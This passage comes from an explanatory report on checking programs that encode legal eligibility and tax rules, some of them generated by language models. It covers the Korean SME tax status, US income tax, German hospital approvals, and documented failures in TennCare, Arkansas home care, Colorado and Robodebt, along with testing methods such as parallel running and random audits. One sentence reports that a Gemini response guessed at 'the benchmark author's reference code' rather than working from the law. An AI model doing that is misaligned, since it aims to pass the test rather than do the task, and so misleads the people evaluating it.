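- The rest were close to the ceiling or depended on whether the addendum applied.

Most of these errors seem to come from missing facts rather than misreadings of the law. For example, the program counted a small subsidiary of a large conglomerate as an SME because it had no data on who owned the company. The competition authority's list of business groups partly confirms this. The list includes the owners of 333 firm-years. The program classified 136 of those firm-years as SMEs, while the companies themselves classified only 12 that way. However, Bae classified the sample without ownership data, so the percentages are rough.

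The companies may also have misstated their SME status. The audit of their accounts doesn't cover these statements, and a company might misread the law or use another statute's definition. Without official certificates, nobody can tell how much of the 11% disagreement comes from errors in the disclosures. A program with 89% agreement could be right more often than that, or less often if it makes the same mistakes as the companies.

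Bae also used the disclosures to make one decision about the program, which was when the grace period starts. Where two possible starting dates gave different answers, the earlier one matched 280 of 370 disclosures, so Bae chose it. A program adjusted to fit a record will tend to agree with that record, so Bae chose the date again using half the companies and tested it on the other half. It still did better, by 89.2% to 86.8%. This test guards against fitting the peculiarities of particular companies, but not against a mistake that companies generally share.

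Bae is not a lawyer. One practising lawyer reviewed the main readings behind the program and agreed with them, including the one without a later grace period. Any office that builds a program this way would need more legal review.

### American taxes and German hospitals

Bae repeated the exercise with two other rules. For American income tax, the outside standard was TAXSIM, a calculator that economists use for research. Bae ran it on 2,000 invented returns for 2013 to 2022. The yearly amounts matter much more in the United States than in Korea. Applying the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half of the returns.

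Gemini could supply most of these amounts without being given them. Its programs matched TAXSIM to the dollar on 97.0% of returns when it was given no legal text and on 97.3% when it had the statute and that year's figures. GPT-OSS 120B could supply fewer. Its programs came within 1% of TAXSIM on 31% of returns with the statute alone and on 57% with the year's figures as well.

Some of the remaining differences came from TAXSIM. The statute reduces a certain exemption in steps, as Gemini's programs did, while TAXSIM uses a smooth approximation that differs by $2 to $52. Bae had also planned to include 2023, but TAXSIM used some 2022 figures for that year. For a single 66-year-old with an income of $593,000, it calculated a tax of $176,593, while the official figures give $173,949.50. Bae noticed the problem only because the generated programs gave different results, and dropped 2023.

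Under the German rule, a hospital may perform certain complex procedures, such as pancreatic surgery, if it forecasts that it will treat enough patients and the health insurers don't have "justified substantial doubts" about the forecast. Bae compared 7,845 decisions with those of a program that approves a hospital if it reached the minimum number of cases or an exception applied. The program matched 90% of the decisions and found 85% of the 648 refusals. Approving every hospital would have matched 92% of the decisions, because the insurers seldom refused, but would have missed every refusal.

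The program fails mostly on hospitals that have fewer cases than the minimum and no exception. The insurers let 34% of these hospitals operate in 2021 and 64% in 2022, when hospitals could cite the pandemic to explain low numbers. A program can check the number of cases and flag a hospital for review, but Bae concludes that no threshold can decide whether a doubt is justified. A programmer who chose a cut-off that fitted the 2021 decisions would have added a rule that is not in the law, based on one year of the insurers' habits.

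One of Gemini's responses for this rule began with a code fragment, part of a guess at "the benchmark author's reference code". Bae's system ran the fragment, which returned no answer for 88% of the cases.

### Past decisions as an oracle

Many offices have records that could serve the same purpose. Tax authorities and benefits agencies keep past applications and the decisions on them. Appeal bodies publish or store rulings, and auditors recheck samples of files, as American states do with SNAP cases. Courts and elections also produce usable records. Bae cites a study by Coppola in which competing readings of Italy's electoral law, applied to the 2022 votes, elected different members of parliament. A reading that does not reproduce the official result cannot be the one officials used.

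Past decisions are the most plentiful of these records and the easiest to misuse. Suppose a SNAP office has always misread the rules by counting everyone at an address as one household, and this changes the decision for 4% of applicants. A new program with the same error will match nearly every past decision, while a correct program will match only 96%. If the office picks the program that best matches its files, it will pick the one that repeats the error and refuses Maya.

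Random mistakes in the files do less damage. If caseworkers enter the wrong result in a share e of cases, regardless of which program would be right, the difference between two programs' scores is multiplied by 1 − 2e, as in Bae's comparison. With 10% of results wrong, a program that is 4 points better appears 3.2 points better, so a large enough sample still ranks the two correctly. The kind of mistakes in a record therefore matters as well as the number.

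Appeals can correct a shared misreading, because someone has challenged the office's interpretation. The Supreme Court of Korea (2016) dismissed a tax office's appeal against a company that had won in the lower court. The dispute was over the grace period for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) in tax law. A tester who used the tax office's original decision as the expected answer could have marked a correct program as wrong.

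Appeals are a skewed sample because people rarely appeal when an office wrongly approves them, and some accept a wrong refusal. Appeals are therefore useful as difficult test cases but unsuitable for estimating an error rate. Audited files are better for that purpose if the auditor selects them at random and decides each case again from the law, without relying on the agency's manual or the earlier result.

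A tester also has to apply the law that was in force at the time of each decision. Asia Business Daily's *SMEs' 'Graduation Deferral' Extended to 5 Years... Support for Market Settlement* reports that the Korean grace period has grown from three years to five since Bae's study period. A program that uses the new period could disagree with a correct decision from 2020, and changing the program to match that decision would make it wrong for current cases. The tester therefore needs the date of each old decision and the facts the office had then. A database that keeps only the latest address or income may no longer contain those facts.

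## Case records of deployed decision systems

Court records, audits and inquiries show how decision systems have applied wrong rules to the public. People wrote the four systems described here, which began in Tennessee, Arkansas, Colorado and Australia before ChatGPT existed. Some of their faults were misreadings, but others were coding errors, bad data or deliberate policy, and the records don't always show which.

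### Tennessee's health insurance program

Medicaid is American public health insurance for people with low incomes. Tennessee's version, TennCare, covers about 1.7 million people, who can qualify under more than 40 categories. In 2019, the state began using software called TEDS, built by the consulting firm Deloitte, to decide who qualifies. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, in *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), ruled that "programming errors and design defects" had kept TennCare from consistently considering every category before it ended people's coverage.

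Several of the categories are for people who used to receive Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit for disabled or elderly people with very little money. The "disabled adult child" category covers people who became disabled before age 22 and lost SSI because they began receiving Social Security payments on a parent's record. The state must ignore those payments when it calculates their income. In the Pickle category, named after an amendment to federal law, the state ignores only the cost-of-living increases since the person lost SSI.

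Suppose someone receives $1,500 a month from Social Security, including $300 in cost-of-living increases, and the income limit is $914. In the disabled adult child category, this person's countable income is zero, so they qualify. In the Pickle category, it is $1,200, which is over the limit.

This happened to Michael Hill, one of the plaintiffs. When the state moved his record into TEDS in January 2019, the system mistakenly put him in the Pickle category, found his income too high and began to end his coverage. His lawyers wrote to TennCare in June 2019 to point out the right category, and TennCare restored him to it in April 2020.

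TennCare argued that TEDS does check every category, and that the wrong answers came from inaccurate data, workers' mistakes or other defects. The court held TennCare responsible either way, but the argument may be partly true. The code for disabled adult children could have been correct, in which case it would have passed a unit test that supplied the right marker. But until April 2023 the state did not properly load the markers that identify these people.

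The court's findings include several other kinds of fault:

| What happened | Apparent cause |
|---|---|
| TennCare merged two families because they had the same case number in the old system | Bad data |
| Some parents received transitional coverage, but TEDS did not automatically give it to their children | A coding error or a misreading |
| A worker found no disability marker in its "normal place" and looked no further | A worker's mistake |
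| Letters ending coverage cited 95 pages of rules instead of the relevant one | A known fault that officials put off fixing |
| TennCare closed appeals without a hearing if its lawyers saw no "valid factual dispute" | A deliberate policy, which the court found unlawful |

Nobody had misread the definition of a household, although the merged families resemble the output of the SNAP program that counts everyone at an address. TennCare sent one family's letters to the wrong address, got no reply, and ended their coverage. A mother and her five children lost coverage for seven weeks, and she missed an operation that TennCare had already approved.

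The fault in children's transitional coverage is harder to classify. If the specification gave the coverage to the whole family, the programmers made a coding error. If it mentioned only the parents, its author may have misread the law. The findings of fact don't quote the specification. They also don't describe any testing before the launch, so it is unclear whether anyone had tried the program on a family like this one. Escher and colleagues note more generally that people can identify a bug from audits and court cases, but can only speculate about where it came from.

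### Home care in Arkansas

In 2016, Arkansas began using a formula to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person received. Nurses had previously used their own judgement. Under the new system, an assessor filled in a questionnaire, and software used about 60 of the answers to sort the person into a category with a fixed number of hours. About 4,000 of the 8,000 people in the scheme faced cuts, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the lawyers who sued the state.

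Some of the cuts were mistakes. During the case, lawyers discovered that the vendor's software did not properly account for diabetes or cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people (The Markup, 2020). In court, a designer of the formula exposed a mistake by working out just one plaintiff's category by hand from her assessment. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had been using the wrong calculation.

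The errors involving diabetes and cerebral palsy were of different kinds. The vendor mistakenly believed that a version of the formula without diabetes was the right one, and its programmers coded that version correctly. The designer later described the choice between versions as marginal, and New York also used the one without diabetes. The vendor admitted that the cerebral palsy fault was a coding error. Separately, the state had chosen how many hours of care each category should get, so even a program without errors could have cut many people's care.

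The state seems to have done little checking beforehand. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who led the case, says in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that Arkansas had not projected the size of the cuts. He also says that for more than a year and a half, nobody on its staff could explain how the formula worked. De Liban was the state's opponent, but the admission in court makes his account easier to believe.

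A state judge barred the formula in May 2018 because Arkansas had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The ruling therefore contains no estimate of how often the software was wrong.

### Colorado's extra rules

In the mid-2000s, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the Colorado Benefits Management System, which decides on food assistance, Medicaid and other benefits. The system's errors included denying Medicaid to eligible pregnant women and asking food assistance applicants whether they were "beggars", a term that appears in no law or official guidance, as Escher and colleagues report.

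In 2008, Colorado repaid $9.4 million to the US Department of Agriculture because of errors in processing SNAP cases, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). Wrong rules can cause such errors, but so can overworked staff, since a county worker could have to go through 80 screens for a moderately complex application.

Danielle Keats Citron (2008) argues in *Technological Due Process* that programmers inevitably change rules when they put them into code, and that the public, elected officials and courts can't review the changes. "Inevitably" may be too strong for a simple table of income limits. An invented rule like the one about beggars is fairly easy to prevent. If the programmers had been required to cite the section of law behind each question on the form, they would have had nothing to cite for that one. The same requirement would not reveal a missing rule,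 such as the SNAP exception for people under 22 who live with their parents.

Escher and colleagues note that government contractors often leave testing before launch out of their proposals to lower their bids. An agency that wants tests therefore has to ask for them in the contract.

### Income averaging in Australia

Australia's welfare agency pays unemployment benefits each fortnight, based on what a person earns in that fortnight. Under Robodebt, the agency took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the fortnights, and demanded money back if the result didn't match what the person had reported.

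Suppose someone claims benefits for 13 fortnights while earning nothing, then finds a job and earns $2,000 in each of the next 13. They report all of this correctly and owe nothing. Their income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. Robodebt would treat them as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and could claim back much of what they were paid in benefits.

The arithmetic in this example is correct, and a program that did it would pass any test based on averaging. The fault was in the scheme's design rather than a programmer's slip, and it was probably not an innocent misreading of the law. A royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging did not fit the law. Escher and colleagues cite later assessments that blame the design on officials' wish to be "tough on welfare" and reduce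 spending. The developers could have followed standards that lawyers and officials had put forward, but chose a cheaper design. The same attitudes may have led to rushed development and a lack of testing.

More testing might not have stopped the scheme, because people in government already knew about the error, which an expert would have found in minutes by working through the example above. In 2019, after legal challenges, the government conceded in court that averaged income alone was not a sufficient basis for a debt.

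### Why lawsuits don't give error rates

These records are good evidence of how errors happen and what harm they do, but not of how common the errors are, because people go to court when something has gone wrong and lawyers look for plaintiffs with strong cases.

The same issue came up in the Tennessee trial. The plaintiffs' expert on disability access had studied thousands of pages of documents, but the judge excluded his testimony, partly because the plaintiffs seemed to have selected the sources. He had not drawn a random sample of case files or looked at how many disabled people renewed their coverage successfully. The experiences of a few dozen people prove that TEDS had serious defects, but they can't show whether it wrongly decided 1% of cases or 10%.

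### Language models and the 2025 benefit changes

American states are changing their benefits software to comply with the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a 2025 federal law that tightened work requirements and requires more frequent eligibility checks. The new Medicaid rules on reporting work take effect in January 2027, according to the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub's *A Technical Guide for States to Reduce Procedural Terminations* (2026). The guide warns that millions of people could lose coverage through red tape or administrative errors, in addition to those who lose it under the rules themselves. Digital Government Hub reports that even before these changes, a state official described updating the code in old systems as "a scramble".

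Axios lists several examples from 2026 of states also bringing AI into benefits offices. Some states are introducing chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid eligibility, Florida's legislature included an AI system for checking SNAP eligibility in its 2027 budget, and New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on unemployment claims. In the chatbot and New Hampshire examples, the model helps people ask questions or submit information. Axios doesn't mention a model writing the code for the rules in any of these examples.

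Contractors probably use language models to write some of this code, as programmers elsewhere do, but outsiders can't easily find out. Digital Government Hub found that no US government agency published its eligibility code as open source. Many AI developers treat the workings of their products as trade secrets.

For the same reason, a lack of reported failures would be weak evidence that model-written rules are correct. Someone who is wrongly refused doesn't know who or what wrote the faulty line of code. Even a long trial may not establish this, and the Tennessee findings identify Deloitte but not who wrote particular rules. The court's decision also came more than five years after the launch of TEDS, and at that pace a judgement on a program released today would come in 2032.

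### Running the old and new systems together

Before releasing a new program, an agency can run it on current cases while the old system still makes the decisions. Staff then look into the cases where the two systems give different answers. This method, called parallel running, doesn't require anyone to work out the correct answers in advance.

Arkansas could have done a simple test of its home care formula by running existing assessments through it and comparing the results with people's current hours of care. The state expected some differences because it considered the nurses' decisions about hours inconsistent. But the comparison would have shown that about half the people in the program faced cuts. If the state had then grouped the results by diagnosis, large cuts for people with cerebral palsy might have led someone to check that part of the code.

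Comparing two systems' decisions takes staff time. Before the pandemic, TennCare handled about 100,000 annual renewals each month. If two systems disagreed on 2% of them and each disagreement took 20 minutes to check, the checks would take about 670 hours a month, or four full-time jobs. Grouping similar differences would reduce this, since a single wrong rule may account for hundreds of cases.

When the law changes, the old and new programs should give different answers for some people, so the agency can first run the new program with the new rule switched off. Every answer should then match the old system's, and any difference needs an explanation. Next, the agency can switch the rule on and check that answers change only for people the new law affects. For Medicaid's work rules, a changed answer for a child would be an obvious warning.

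Parallel running, like any comparison of two programs, misses mistakes that both programs share, which can include errors in data. If staff copy a wrong category into both systems before the comparison, the answers will agree.

### Starting with a few counties

Amanda Renteria, the head of Code for America, a nonprofit that works on government technology, recommends in Axios that agencies try AI programs in small counties before using them statewide. She also suggests watching for sharp drops in the number of people found eligible. Her advice is based on experience, not on a measurement of how many errors such trials catch.

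Suppose a county normally refuses 600 of 2,000 applications a month. Chance would usually move that figure by no more than about 40. A misreading that wrongly refuses another 4% of applicants adds 80 refusals, which the county should notice. One that affects 0.5% adds only 10, which nobody would notice. The total may not change at all if a misreading wrongly refuses some people and wrongly approves others, as the SNAP program does.

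The trial also has to last long enough for errors to appear. The Tennessee plaintiffs' records went into TEDS between January and May 2019. Hill's went in on 19 January, but TennCare did not send the letter ending his Medicaid coverage until 23 May, a week before the statewide launch. Since most people in Medicaid renew once a year, a trial of a few months would miss many errors that appear only at renewal.

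A 2026 Colorado law provides for replacing the state's benefits technology and organising its counties into at most twelve groups by July 2028. This may give the state a good opportunity to introduce the new software in stages. It could move one group, wait for a round of renewals, and correct the errors before moving the next.

### Rechecking a sample of decisions

After release, experts can pick decisions at random and redo them from the law. Colorado already reviews Medicaid decisions from its benefits system every month, according to a guide by the Colorado Department of Health Care Policy and Financing. In SNAP, states also have reviewers check refusals and closed cases. A review limited to people who receive benefits would miss a wrong refusal like Maya's.

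A small sample is enough to detect a common fault. For *Medicaid Correspondence* (Colorado Office of the State Auditor, 2023), auditors read 80 letters from the benefits system and found at least one problem in 72 (90%).

A random sample can miss a small group altogether. Reviewers would do better to start with an outside record, such as a list of people whose Social Security payments come from a parent's work history, and check how the program treated them. This would work better than taking a few files from each TennCare category recorded in TEDS, because TEDS lists Hill under Pickle.

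The reviewer also needs to look beyond the program's screens. A TennCare worker found no marker in the "normal place" and wrongly concluded that the person belonged in a different category. The person's mother then sent documents showing that he still qualified, but TennCare ignored them.

Errors can persist after they are found. TennCare defended itself in court by citing its quality control reviews and the audits it reported to the federal government, but the judge found that it had known about the systemwide faults and been slow to correct them. TennCare added questions about past SSI payments to its forms only in September 2023, more than four years after the launch.

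### What appeals reveal

Appeals bring errors to an agency's attention without the agency having to sample cases. Between March 2019 and October 2022, TennCare received 88,604 timely appeals about ending or renewing coverage. It settled 74,629 of them, or 84%, in favour of the person appealing, without a hearing.

That figure should worry any agency, but it doesn't mean that 84% of TennCare's decisions were wrong, because people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. Some appeals may also have succeeded because the person sent in a missing document, in which case the program had applied the rule correctly to the information it had.

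Low success rates on appeal can be just as misleading. At one point in Arkansas, 196 people had appealed and only nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds. The formula was wrong for hundreds of people, but they couldn't point out the mistake because they couldn't see how the formula worked. Citron adds that hearing officers tend to presume a computer system is right.

Reversed decisions are more useful if the agency records which rule each one concerned. If it only restores each person's coverage, the fault remains. In May 2023, TennCare told a paralysed man who needs 11 hours of nursing a day that his coverage would end, then reinstated him eight days later. It made the same mistake in June. In August, a worker ended his coverage again, this time without notice.

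### Why people don't appeal

Many people who are wrongly refused never appear in these figures. Some don't know they have lost anything. One father in Tennessee learned that his daughter's coverage had ended when an order of medical supplies didn't arrive. Another family found out from their son's doctor eight months after he lost coverage, and TennCare closed their appeal as too late. The normal deadline for appeals was 40 days, and people had to appeal within 20 days to keep their coverage during the appeal.

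Others have no reason to suspect a mistake. TennCare wrote in its letters that "we looked at you for different kinds of coverage". Hill's sister took this to mean that TennCare had considered him as a disabled adult child. The district court found such statements misleading. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy (2025), an advocacy group, reports that an audit in Colorado found that more than 85% of people refused for not providing information had never been told what information was needed.

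TennCare's call centre trained its staff to suggest a new application to people who had missed the deadline. A new application doesn't count as an appeal, and it goes through the same software. One woman with severe lung disease applied twice after losing her coverage, and TennCare wrongly refused her both times because it failed to recognise that she received SSI. She avoided treatment for two months, partly because she didn't believe an appeal would succeed.

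People also rarely complain about errors in their favour. KSUT's *State audit sharply criticizes financial oversight of paid family leave* (2025) reports that Colorado charged about 30,000 businesses the wrong rate for unemployment insurance after the faulty launch of another computer system. Some overpaid, by about $5 million in total, and others underpaid. Business owners complained to reporters about being overcharged, but those who had underpaid had no reason to complain.

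An agency can partly make up for these gaps by drawing a random sample of people who were refused and did not appeal, and having an expert decide their cases again. If the expert overturns many of the refusals, the low number of appeals was not evidence that the program worked.
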